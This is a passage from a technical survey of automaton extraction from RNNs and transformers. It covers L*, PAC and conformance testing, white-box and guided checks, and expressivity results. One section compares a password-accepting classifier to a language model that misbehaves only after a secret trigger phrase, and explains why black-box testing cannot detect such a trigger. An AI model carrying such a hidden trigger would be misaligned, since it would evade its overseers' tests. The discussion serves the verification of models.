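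A transformer can run the checks in two attention steps, however long the string is. In the first step, each position after the first attends to the symbol just before it and sets a flag if that symbol equals its own. The first position sets a flag if it holds a 1. In the second step, the last position checks whether there is a flag anywhere in the string and that its own symbol is not 0.

The behavioural states belong to the function that the network computes, which may differ from the one its trainers intended. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests for this with a method based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. One measure takes pairs of sequences that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. A transformer trained on championship Othello games scored 0.00, where a perfect model scores 1.00. The model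 thus distinguished between move sequences that lead to the same position.

### The argument that there are no states to extract

Zhang and colleagues consider transformers stateless by design because they process all the symbols of a string at once. In the BERT-type models they studied, every position attends to every other, so adding a symbol changes the vectors at all positions, including the marker whose final vector determines the classification. To classify 0101, the model starts again from the four symbols and does not reuse the vector it computed for 010. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the state transitions in their method as a simulation, not a true picture of how the transformer works.

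Most large language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vectors at earlier positions stay the same when a new token arrives. For each token, software stores two vectors per layer in a key-value cache. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets, and the value holds the information the token passes on. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) write decoding with this cache as a recurrence. At step t, each layer takes the new token's vector and the old cache (K, V), appends the new key and value, and computes its output from the enlarged cache. A decoder therefore has a transition function, and the cache is its state.

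The cache that serves as the transformer's state grows with every token. In measurements on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the cache took up 2.18 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens, or about half a megabyte per token. Prefixes of different lengths never have the same cache, so an automaton with one state per cache would need infinitely many states.

Different caches can lead to the same behaviour. The caches for 01 and 0101 differ in size, but a model that has learned (01)* responds identically after both, whatever comes next. Oren and colleagues found that models could lose much of the cache with little effect on their outputs. They capped the cache's size and, whenever it was full, dropped the token with the lowest attention score. When predicting the text of whole books, the models came within 0.4 points of their normal perplexity (a measure of prediction error) with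 one eighth of the cache. The models needed about half of the cache to answer questions about details in long papers.

### The reply: from a whole prefix to a state

Adriaensen and Maene reply by comparing a transformer to the extended transition function δ̂. A network that recognises a regular language has to respond as if it had access to the automaton's state after each prefix, and a transformer can compute that state directly from the prefix. On this view, the surrogate RNN that Zhang and colleagues trained is unnecessary.

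For extraction, δ̂ works as well as the one-step function δ, because L* infers every transition from queries about whole strings and never has to set the target's state directly.

The reply is stronger as a claim about behavioural states than as a claim about activations. An RNN that has learned (01)* must have different hidden vectors after 0 and after 1, because all its later behaviour depends on that vector. A transformer trained only to accept or reject can have the same final vector after both prefixes, since it rejects both and can attend to the earlier symbols when the next one arrives. This matters for Adriaensen and Maene's equivalence test, which partitions those final vectors, but not for a method that uses only outputs. Their main experiments avoid the problem by training the transformer to output the state.

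*Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) defines a state encoder as any function that maps a string to a sequence of states in which the i-th state depends only on the first i symbols. The definition does not require each state to be computed from the previous one, so it covers decoder transformers as well as DFAs.

Their simplest example is a generator for (01)* that records only the latest symbol. At the start or after a 1, it allows a 0 or the end of the string. After a 0, it allows only a 1. It generates exactly the strings of (01)* with only two behavioural states, because it responds the same way at the start and after a 1. It has no dead state, because even after 11, which it never generates, it allows a 0 or the end of the string. L* would correctly return a two-state machine for this generator and a three-state machine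 for a classifier of the same language.

A model can also keep its state in the text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes a transformer that simulates a machine by writing the machine's current state into each symbol it outputs and reading it back at the next step. The transformer is then equivalent to the machine on strings over this enlarged alphabet, not on the original strings. A learner would have to use the enlarged alphabet in its queries.

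### Positional embeddings and determinism

Zhang and colleagues give a second reason for using a surrogate. A transformer adds a positional embedding, a vector that encodes position, to each token's vector, so the same token enters the network as different vectors at different positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the transformer is inherently non-deterministic.

Calling a transformer non-deterministic because of its positional embeddings misuses the term. An automaton is non-deterministic if the same state and symbol can lead to several next states. In the string 0101, the two 0s enter the transformer as different vectors, but the third position gets the same embedding on every run. The output is therefore still a fixed function of the string, which is all that the Myhill–Nerode theorem requires.

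Positional embeddings can change the number of states. The response to the next symbol may depend on its position as well as the preceding symbols, so the automaton may have to track the position. If the embeddings repeat every p positions, this multiplies the number of states by at most p. Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that repeating embeddings let some transformers recognise (00)*, the strings of 0s of even length, which they otherwise can't. An embedding that marks the middle of the string lets them recognise the strings #aᵐ#bᵐ#, which have equally many a's and b's. An automaton for that language needs infinitely many states.

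Zhang and colleagues also say that transformers would struggle with formal languages without positional embeddings. This is true of their BERT-type models, which could not otherwise tell 01 from 10, but not of decoders, where no position attends to later ones, so the order of the symbols affects the result.

In real systems, randomness can come from sampling or rounding, but not from positional embeddings. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. A service that adds the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next can therefore return slightly different probabilities for the same string.

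### When the number of states is finite

A simple transformer can have infinitely many behavioural states. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026), the proportions of the tokens summarise the history in a single-layer transformer without position encodings. Suppose such a transformer attends equally to all positions and outputs the share of 1s so far. The share is zero after both 0 and 00, but adding a 1 makes it 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. Whenever two prefixes contain different numbers of 0s or 1s, some continuation leads to different outputs, so no finite automaton computes this function exactly.

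Rounding the output can still leave infinitely many states. Suppose the network reports only whether more than half of the symbols are 1s. After n 0s, it takes n + 1 further 1s to change the answer, so each n needs its own state.

A limit on context length makes the number of states finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) considers any model with T possible tokens that sees at most K of them and drops the oldest when the window is full. What the model does next depends only on the contents of the window, so it has at most T + T² + … + Tᴷ states, not counting the empty window. For T = 2 and K = 3, that is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, which gives roughly 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions between them at about 10⁹⁶³², and the number of training tokens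 at 5 × 10¹¹.

Most of these windows contain gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that roughly T·bᴷ⁻¹ are plausible, where b is the typical number of plausible next tokens. Even with b = 10, GPT-3 would have about 10²⁰⁵² states. L* also queries implausible strings, so it can't ignore the gibberish windows.

These figures are upper limits. A model that looks only at the last token has at most T behavioural states after a non-empty prefix, however long its window is. At the other extreme, every window can be a separate state. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model on a sequence in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even. The next digit depends on all three digits in the window, the one after that on the last two of them and the new digit, and the third on the last of them and the two new digits. Together, these responses determine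 the original three digits, so the eight full windows are eight separate states.

An exact state count can be misleading. Under the same rule, a model that computes whether the last 2,048 binary symbols contain an odd number of 1s has 2²⁰⁴⁸ behavioural states, or about 10⁶¹⁶. Yet the two-state parity DFA gives the same answer on every string of up to 2,048 symbols. Nearly all the states of the exact automaton are needed only to describe the model's errors on longer strings.

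The software around a model partly determines whether it has a fixed window. Oren and colleagues argue that large language models are unbounded, because they never drop anything from the cache and can process as many tokens as memory allows. Zekri and colleagues instead assume that the oldest token drops out.

### Which languages idealised transformers recognise

Theorists have also derived limits from the architecture itself by analyzing simplified transformers. Their results depend heavily on the assumptions about attention, numerical precision, masking and position encoding.

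Yang, Chiang and Angluin study hard attention, in which each position copies information from the single position with the highest score. Their main result is for transformers with no position encoding and with strict masking, which prevents a position from attending to itself. Precision is unlimited, but only finitely many different values can occur because hard attention copies one vector instead of averaging many. These transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are those that can be built from single symbols and the empty string using union, concatenation and complement, but not the star operation. The language (01)* is star-free despite the star in its usual notation, as its definition by four exclusions shows.

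A star-free language has a counter-free DFA, in which repeating the same string eventually stops changing the state. The parity DFA is not counter-free, because every 1 switches its state. Transformers of this kind therefore can't recognise parity.

Small changes in the assumptions change the class of languages the model can recognize. If positions may attend to themselves, as in standard transformers, the model can't distinguish a single symbol from an immediate repetition of it, so it can't recognize (01)*. Position encodings made of sine waves with rational frequencies extend the class to all regular languages in AC⁰, those decidable by Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. This extended class includes (00)* but not parity.

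Yang, Svete and colleagues extend the main result to language models. Transformers with strict masking, hard attention and no position encoding can produce exactly the same next-token distributions as counter-free PDFAs. The analogy to PDFAs therefore holds exactly for this idealised transformer, although Weiss and colleagues expected it to break down.

Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. Li and Cotterell (2025, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*) analyse soft-attention transformers with fixed precision, strict masking and no position encoding. Such transformers correspond to partially ordered DFAs, which never return to a state once they have left it. A partially ordered DFA can recognise the strings that begin with 0 and contain a later 1, since each condition, once met, stays met. The DFA for (01)* goes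 from state A to state B and back, so these transformers can't act as classifiers for that language.

Rounding causes this restriction. If attention is spread equally over n positions, each gets the weight 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough. A transformer can still compute whether some property held at any earlier position, but it needs two layers. The first attends to all earlier positions with the property and fails when there are too many. The second attends only to the positions with the property where the first layer detected an earlier case. There are never too many of these, so the second layer fails only when the property held exactly once. The first layer gives the right answer in that case, so combining the two works at any length.

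Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, connect the one-way order of the states to the cache. The transformer can add to the cache but can't remove anything from it, so the automaton can't return to a state it has left.

Li and Cotterell tested the theory by training transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one of 15 runs reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages inside the predicted class, but no run did so on any language outside it. On (01)*, which is outside the class, the best run reached 87.7%, while an LSTM, a type of RNN, reached 100%. These results match the theory, but the proof does not fully explain them. The theoretical limit arises when attention weights round to zero, which did not happen on strings this short. Adriaensen and Maene's transformers,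 which had position encoding, did learn (01)*, so position encoding also matters.

| Attention | Masking | Position encoding | Languages recognised | (01)* | (00)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | strict | none | star-free | yes | no |
| Hard | non-strict | none | star-free and insensitive to repeated symbols | no | no |
| Hard | strict | sine waves, rational frequencies | regular and in AC⁰ | yes | yes |
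| Soft, fixed precision | strict | none | those of partially ordered DFAs | no | no |

The table covers classifiers, but a generator can sometimes do more. A fixed-precision transformer can implement the two-state generator for (01)* because that generator needs only the latest symbol. It applies its rule at every symbol, while the classifier fails because it has to classify the whole string at the end. However, Yang, Svete and colleagues prove that neither a fixed-precision classifier nor a fixed-precision generator can handle (001)*, which requires tracking whether the model has just read one 0 or two.

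Transformers can express more languages with higher numerical precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls arbitrary precision unrealistic and says a common compromise is to let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. With a constant number of bits, transformers stay within AC⁰, even if they can write a logarithmic number of intermediate steps. With enough precision, soft attention can express parity, though transformers have failed to learn it in experiments.

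### Small transformers with enormous automata

Even when an exact automaton exists, it may be far too large to build. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that hard-attention transformers can be doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent automaton. They consider transformers with no position encoding and any rational weights, though their examples need only fixed-precision integers.

The construction requires the input to contain a counter. In a small version, the transformer accepts only strings that list the four-bit numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter and the separator #. At each #, the transformer attends to the previous # and checks that the number has increased by one. This check is the same at every #, so the transformer only has to be large enough to compare two four-bit numbers. But every accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols,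 and a DFA that accepts only strings of this length needs at least 97 states. If the numbers have n bits instead of four, the length of the accepted strings grows exponentially in n, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially.

A second level of counting makes the gap doubly exponential. The string consists of many rows, each with 2ⁿ numbered cells. Besides comparing neighbours within a row, the transformer compares each cell with the most recent cell with the same number, directly above it, and checks that the two fit together. With suitable rules, the rows must record every step of a machine that counts through all numbers of 2ⁿ bits. The shortest accepted string then has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. An automaton that accepts anything accepts some string shorter than its number of states, since a shortest path to an accepting state never visits a state twice. The automaton therefore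 needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states. This bound is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 10⁷⁷ for n = 8.

An RNN can't reach this extreme, because a hidden state of D numbers with k bits each allows at most 2^(kD) states, a single exponential. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove a matching upper limit for transformers, which always have an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size.

L* is efficient relative to the number of states in the automaton, not the size of the network, so on a transformer from this family it would need more queries than anyone could run. It would probably make no progress at all, because every query it made would return "reject", as with the classifier that accepts a single 40-bit string. Inspecting the weights does not solve the problem in general either. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string, or whether two of them are equivalent, is EXPSPACE-complete,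 which under standard assumptions means that the worst case takes doubly exponential time. For DFAs, both problems take polynomial time.

The result may be milder for soft attention with fixed precision, whose succinctness Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open. Henry and colleagues prove that if two such transformers without position encodings agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. One of their two bounds on this length is the binomial coefficient "rL + s choose s", where L is the larger network's number of layers, s is the size of the alphabet and r is a constant that depends on the number format. This bound grows only with the square of L when there are two symbols, but it is astronomically large for a real language model with tens of thousands of tokens. They also report that no algorithm can compute such a bound in general for transformers with logarithmic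 or unlimited precision.

These results all concern the worst case. Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed the weights rather than training them, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers.

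## Checking a candidate automaton without looking inside the model

L* stops only when an equivalence query gets the answer "yes". In the run on (01)*, the answer came from someone who knew the language. A trained network can't answer such a query because it responds to one string at a time, so a program has to search for a string on which the network and the candidate automaton disagree. If the search stops too early, L* returns a wrong automaton without warning. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, points out that different learning algorithms return the same automaton if the check finds every counterexample. Differences in the final result therefore come from the check.

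### Why testing cannot prove equality

Passing a finite set of tests proves that the candidate equals the target only if one already knows something about the target. If the longest test string has n symbols, the target can agree with the candidate on every string of up to n symbols and still disagree on a single string of n + 1 symbols.

A limit on string length makes the problem finite, but the number of tests can still be enormous. The classifier that accepts only one 40-bit string is like a login screen with a single password. With a password of k bits, each wrong guess rules out only one string, so a learner may have to test all 2^k strings to check whether the one-state DFA that rejects everything is correct. At 1,000 tests per second, this takes about 17 minutes for 20 bits, 35 years for 40 bits and 37 million years for 60 bits. A language model that misbehaves only after a secret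 phrase poses the same problem.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved a version of this result using an adversary who has not yet chosen the password. The adversary answers "no" to every guess while at least two strings remain possible. Each answer eliminates at most one string, so a learner who knows there is exactly one password may still need 2^k − 1 queries. Equivalence queries don't help in this setting because the learner may propose only languages with a single string, and the adversary can return that string as the counterexample. L* can also propose the empty language, whose only counterexample is the password.

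The difficulty of the search also depends on how much the target's answers reveal. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) studies programs that indicate, when they reject a string, whether some continuation would make it valid. This lets a learner find a 40-bit password in at most 40 queries by working out one bit at a time. A classifier that only accepts or rejects doesn't give this information.

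### Random sampling and its guarantee

Angluin showed how to replace each equivalence query with random tests. The learner draws strings from a fixed probability distribution D and compares the target's label for each string with the candidate's. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If a set number of strings produces none, the learner accepts the candidate. For the i-th equivalence query, this number is

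q(i) = ⌈(1/r) · (ln(1/f) + i · ln 2)⌉

Here r is the highest acceptable error rate, f is the acceptable probability of failure, and the brackets mean rounding up. With probability at least 1 − f, the automaton the learner accepts disagrees with the target on at most a fraction r of the strings drawn from D. Such an automaton is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

If a candidate's error rate is above r, the chance that it passes q independent tests is at most (1 − r)^q, which is at most e^(−rq). The formula for q(i) keeps this chance to at most f/2^i on the i-th equivalence query. The chance of accepting such a candidate on any query is therefore at most f/2 + f/4 + f/8 and so on, which never exceeds f however many queries the learner asks.

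For r = f = 0.01, the formula gives these numbers:

| Equivalence query | Random strings to test |
|---|---|
| 1st | 530 |
| 2nd | 600 |
| 5th | 808 |
| 10th | 1,154 |
| 100th | 7,392 |

The first ten queries take at most 8,423 tests. Reducing the failure probability f tenfold adds only about 230 tests per query, but halving the error rate r doubles the number of tests.

The number of tests does not depend on the alphabet size, the number of states or the string length, because the guarantee covers only strings drawn from D. If D is uniform over 40-bit strings, the one-state DFA is wrong about the password target on one string in 1.1 trillion. It will almost certainly pass all 530 tests, and the guarantee holds because the error rate is far below 1%. But the guarantee does not cover a user who types in the password every morning, for whom the automaton is wrong every time.

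Mayr and Yovine's 2018 algorithm for neural networks uses this test. It also bounds the learning process so that L* stops even if the network's language is not regular. When L* stops at such a bound, its last hypothesis has not passed the random tests, so Angluin's guarantee does not cover it.

In *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, Zuurmond (2024) tried this approach on LSTMs with r = 0.01 and f = 0.05. One network had learned to recognise strings that contain the sequence 12345 with letters scattered between the digits. In the first run, L* returned a DFA that went back to its start state after a wrong digit instead of rejecting the string for good. Only 24 of 8,928 test strings contained the pattern that reveals this error, so the DFA's error rate was well within the permitted 1%.

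In 119 of 200 later runs, the DFA matched the intended language exactly. However, the network misclassified 38 of the 8,928 test strings, so these DFAs were not perfectly faithful to it. L* learned one or more of the network's mistakes in only five runs. Zuurmond also trained a network on palindromes, a language that no DFA can recognise. The random tests accepted a DFA for it at the 96th equivalence query, which took 6,954 tests. With r = 0.0001 and f = 0.01, L* did not finish within five minutes. It produced DFAs that were generally right about short strings but rejected most long ones.

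### Conformance testing

Software engineers use conformance testing to check whether a program behaves like the automaton that specifies it. One form of it, the W-method, gives a guarantee for every string, on the condition that the target has at most m states. T. S. Chow introduced it in 1978. Each test string has three parts:

- a string that leads to one of the candidate's states, plus one more symbol, so that the tests cover every transition
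- any string of up to m − n symbols, where n is the number of states in the candidate
- a suffix from a set W, chosen so that for every two states of the candidate, some suffix in W separates them.

The last part checks that the target responds as it would in the state that the candidate predicts. The middle part is there to reach states that the candidate lacks. If the target has at most m − n extra states, middle parts of up to m − n symbols are long enough to expose them.

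The first hypothesis in the run on (01)* had two states and wrongly accepted 11. One state accepts and the other rejects, so the empty string is the only suffix W needs. If the tester assumes that the target also has two states, the tests are 0, 1, 00 and 01, and the hypothesis passes all of them. Allowing one extra state adds the strings 10, 11, 000, 001, 010 and 011, and the hypothesis fails on 11 and 001.

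The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states. For a candidate with five states and an alphabet of 28 symbols, allowing five extra states requires about 2.5 billion tests, even if W contains only one suffix. The password problem also remains. The DFA for a 40-bit password has 42 states, so a tester who starts with the one-state candidate has to allow 41 extra states, and the tests then include every 40-bit string.

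It is also hard to choose m. Muškardin notes that a program may have more states than its specification, because bugs can add states. A neural network has no specification that limits its behaviour, and the size of the automaton for its training language does not reliably indicate how many states the network needs. In the experiments below, a network trained on a five-state language needed thousands.

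### Tests guided by the candidate

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues proposed giving up the guarantee but still using the candidate's structure to choose tests. One of their checks, the random-W method, generates a fixed number of tests for each state of the candidate. Each test is a string that leads to the state, followed by a random string and a random suffix from W.

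The random-W method starts the same number of tests from each state, so it explores parts of the automaton that uniform random strings rarely reach. For example, only one of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten avoids the dead state of (01)*. Nearly all random strings of this length therefore use some of their symbols after the point where the string can no longer be accepted.

Their other check, the transition-focus method, walks through the candidate and favours symbols that change its state. With the setting 0.2, it picks such a symbol 80% of the time and one that leaves the state unchanged the other 20%. Muškardin designed it with balanced parentheses in mind, a language in which every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one and letters may appear anywhere. Only the two parentheses, out of 28 symbols, affect whether a string belongs to the language, but uniform sampling mostly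 picks letters.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses the candidate to answer the narrower question of whether every string that the network accepts satisfies a given specification. It alternates between learning an automaton and checking the automaton against the specification. When the automaton accepts a forbidden string, running the network on that string shows whether the network accepts it too or the automaton is wrong. In experiments, this method found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling alone or extracting a complete automaton before checking it. Loops in the automaton often revealed families of misclassified strings.

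Guided tests work only if the candidate already contains useful structure. The one-state candidate for the password target has none, so the random-W method only runs random strings from the start state and is no more likely to find the password than uniform sampling.

### A check that uses hidden states

The 2018 method of Weiss and colleagues is a white-box check, which means it uses the network's internal values. It partitions the RNN's hidden vectors into cells and treats each cell as a state of a second automaton. The first hidden vector to reach a cell determines that state's transitions. The check explores this second automaton breadth-first from the empty string, follows the same symbols in the candidate, and records which candidate state goes with each cell.

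The exploration can end in three ways:

- The network and the candidate give different labels to a string that the check has reached. The string is a counterexample.
- A cell that already goes with one of the candidate's states turns up together with another. A suffix that separates these two states then yields either a counterexample or proof that the partition is too coarse. If the partition is too coarse, a standard classifier called a support vector machine splits the cell in two, and the exploration starts again.
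- No conflict occurs, and the check accepts the candidate.

Suppose an RNN has learned (01)* perfectly, and the candidate is again the two-state hypothesis that accepts 11. If the partition has one cell each for states A, B and D, the check first reaches the cell for the dead state D with the string 1, which puts the candidate in its rejecting state. It reaches the same cell again with 11, which puts the candidate in its accepting state. The network rejects 11, so 11 is a counterexample.

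Now suppose the partition has only two cells, one for accepted strings and one for rejected strings. If the check tries the symbol 0 before 1, the string 0 reaches the rejecting cell first and determines that cell's transitions. The check never continues from the string 1, so it finds no conflict and accepts the wrong hypothesis. If it had tried 1 first, it would have found the conflict at 11.

Weiss and colleagues took two precautions against accepting a candidate too early. The method's first split divides the space along the ten dimensions in which the hidden vectors differ most, creating up to 1,024 cells. They also supplied one accepted and one rejected string at the start. Without these, the check would accept any one-state candidate whose label fits the first few strings, because a single state can't conflict with itself. So the white-box check also misses the password unless someone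 supplies it.

Even with these precautions, the check doesn't prove equivalence, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. They extracted DFAs from 54 networks trained on randomly generated regular languages, and 36 of the DFAs were identical to the training language's own DFA. In one case, the check accepted a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud have since developed another white-box check, which divides the hidden space with hyperplanes.

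### Hidden states against random sampling

Weiss and colleagues compared their white-box check with random sampling on balanced parentheses. They trained two RNNs, a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units. Both classified all roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. They then ran L* with a 400-second limit to extract a DFA. The random sampler tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, starting with the shortest. Both checks received the same two initial strings.

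| Network | Check | Nesting depth the DFA handled | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random sampling | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random sampling | 3 | 94.19% |

On the GRU, the white-box check found ten counterexamples, taking at most 11 seconds for each. Random sampling found two, and the second took 33 seconds. This is expected because random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses. For example, a random six-symbol string has a one in 482 million chance of being ((())), the only one with three levels of nesting.

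The difference was even greater for an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, which classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings correctly. The white-box check found within seconds that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the string supplied at the start.

Uniform sampling alone is therefore a poor substitute for access to activations. But access to activations was not enough on its own either. Weiss and colleagues also grouped the hidden vectors of the same networks with k-means, using up to 100 clusters. The resulting DFAs for balanced parentheses were only roughly right up to depth three, and the DFA for the email network rejected everything.

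### Hidden states against guided tests

Muškardin compared the white-box check, PAC sampling and guided tests on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages that researchers often use as benchmarks. The RNNs had two layers of 50 units and classified all training and validation strings correctly. L* ran for up to 500 seconds with each check. The table gives the number of states in the final DFA, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

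| Tomita language | Hidden states | PAC sampling | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

L* adds a state only when the network's answers require it, so a larger DFA proves that any smaller one for the same network misclassifies some string. By this measure, the white-box check accepted a wrong DFA for languages 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. For language 3, the white-box check and PAC sampling both accepted the five-state DFA of the training language, although the network deviated from that language. The two-state DFA for language 7 did not even describe the training language, 0\*1\*0\*1\*, which needs five states.

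PAC sampling used less information than the white-box check but produced larger DFAs for four of the seven languages. The white-box check did better only on language 6. Access to hidden vectors therefore gave no consistent advantage over random sampling.

Muškardin then used networks trained on balanced parentheses to test more directly whether guided tests could refute DFAs that the other checks had accepted. The white-box check found two counterexamples, )) and (()), in half a second and then accepted the DFA. The random-W method refuted this DFA with six strings, each found in 0.4 to 4.8 seconds. All six were balanced and only three levels deep, such as ((ik()fa)). The transition-focus method needed at most 0.03 seconds per counterexample.

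PAC sampling did no better, even with the strict settings r = 0.001 and f = 0.01 and random strings of 4 to 20 symbols. It found its first counterexample after 8 tests and its second after 2,163. The next DFA passed all 6,685 tests required by Angluin's formula. The random-W method then refuted this DFA after an average of 166 tests, and the transition-focus method after about seven. The PAC guarantee may well have held, because the guided tests don't draw strings from the distribution it covers.

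In a separate pair of runs on Tomita language 3, Muškardin recorded how many tests it took to refute each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | States, PAC sampling | Tests to refute | States, guided tests | Tests to refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2nd | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3rd | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4th | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5th | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6th | 46 | accepted | 257 | 12 |

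The third hypothesis is the DFA for the training language, so refuting it means finding a mistake by the network. The first mistake was hard to find with either guided tests or random sampling. Once L* had added it to the hypothesis, guided tests could start from the new states and quickly found more mistakes nearby, and the tenth hypothesis had 431 states. Random sampling could not use the new states, so each further mistake was about as hard to find as the first.

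On these networks, searching for counterexamples worked better with the candidate's structure than with the hidden vectors, so an output-only method lost nothing by not using the activations. The evidence is limited, because Muškardin reports one representative run per experiment instead of averages, and all the networks were small RNNs. The white-box check also depends on how finely it first divides the hidden space, and Weiss and colleagues recommend a finer initial division when the check seems to have accepted a candidate too early.

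A DFA with more states is not necessarily more accurate on ordinary strings. When Weiss and colleagues ran L* on the email network, the extracted DFA reached 134 states after 178 seconds, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

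## When two next-token distributions count as the same state

A language model returns a probability for each possible next token, so an extraction method needs a rule for how far two distributions may differ and still count as the same state. Extraction from a classifier needs no such rule, because the classifier's label for a string either matches the candidate automaton's label or doesn't. Different rules give different automata for the same network, and under some rules L* no longer guarantees a unique smallest automaton.

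### Why plain L* never finishes on a language model

Weiss and colleagues explain that plain L* needs a finite number of labels, but an RNN may produce a new next-token distribution after every prefix.

Suppose a network has learned the two-state PDFA from earlier, in which a 0 has probability 0.6 at the start and after every 1. The network might give 0 a probability of 0.6013 after 1, 0.5988 after 11 and 0.6004 after 01. L* treats these prefixes as three different states and queries their extensions, for which the network gives more new probabilities. Once L* has covered all prefixes of up to ten symbols, it has 2,047 states, and the table is still not closed.

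Ignoring small differences solves this problem, but not if the table holds the probabilities of whole strings. In this PDFA, no string of three or more symbols has a probability above 0.07. With a tolerance of 0.1, the probabilities of these strings all count as equal, and L* can't distinguish state X from state Y after a long prefix. The conditional probability of a 1, by contrast, is 0.8 after every prefix that ends in 0, however long.

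Weighted L* therefore fills its table with last-token probabilities. The cell in row p and column s holds the probability of the last symbol of s, given p and the earlier symbols of s. For example, the entry in row 0 and column 10 is the probability of a 0 after 01, which is 0.6. The probability of the 1 after the first 0 does not affect the entry.

A last-token probability is undefined if the symbols before it have probability zero. This matters when software restricts what a model may output. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) adapted a related method for this case in *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*.

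### Why tolerance is not transitive

Two probabilities are t-equal if they differ by at most the tolerance t, and two rows are t-equal if their entries are t-equal in every column. With t = 0.1, 0.50 is t-equal to 0.58, and 0.58 is t-equal to 0.66, but 0.50 and 0.66 differ by 0.16, so t-equality is not transitive. Ordinary L* relies on the transitivity of equality to turn each set of equal rows into a state. Under t-equality, 0.58 could share a state with either 0.50 or 0.66, and the data don't determine which.

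In a small example, the target's alphabet has only the symbol a, and its next-token distribution depends on how many a's it has read.

| Prefix | Probability of a | Probability of $ |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| aa or longer | 0.66 | 0.34 |

An exact PDFA for this target needs three states. If errors of up to 0.1 are acceptable, one state is enough, because a PDFA that always continues with probability 0.58 is never off by more than 0.08.

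The tolerance t applies to each token separately, so when there are many tokens, two very different distributions can be t-equal. Suppose one distribution gives probability 0.1 to each of ten tokens, and another gives 0.1 to each of ten different tokens. They are t-equal at t = 0.1, even though no token has positive probability under both.

### How weighted L* builds a PDFA

The table starts with the single row ε and one column for each symbol, including $. Every row therefore contains the complete next-token distribution after its prefix. Weighted L* then expands the table as L* does, but with relaxed versions of the two checks:

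- The table is closed if every one-symbol extension of a row is t-equal to some row that the table already contains.
- The table is consistent if t-equal rows stay t-equal after any one symbol is added to both prefixes. If they don't, the algorithm adds the suffix that separates them as a new column.

Next, the algorithm has to group the rows into states. A valid grouping satisfies two conditions. Each group must be a clique, meaning that all its rows are t-equal to each other, and any symbol must lead from all members of a group to the same group. Putting every row in a group of its own always satisfies both conditions, but it would give far too many states. Weiss and colleagues look for a coarser grouping in four stages:

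1. Put rows in the same group if they are t-equal or if a chain of t-equal rows connects them.
2. Split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol.
3. Split any group that is not a clique. If the entries in one column span n times the tolerance, divide the group along that column into n parts, rounding n up.
4. Repeat the second stage, because splitting groups into cliques may have made some transitions ambiguous again.

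The algorithm does not need to repeat the third stage, since any part of a clique is also a clique.

Each group becomes a state. Its probability for a symbol is an average over the group's prefixes, weighted by how likely a string is to begin with each. If the table contains one of these prefixes extended by a symbol, the transition on that symbol goes to the extended prefix's group. Otherwise it goes to the group whose rows best fit the extended prefix.

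On the small target with t = 0.1, the row for a is t-equal to the row for ε, so the table is closed at once. The first hypothesis has one state, which continues with probability 0.50. The sampled equivalence query soon reaches aa, where the target's probability is 0.66. The algorithm adds a and aa as rows, but the table is still closed and consistent, so it needs no new columns.

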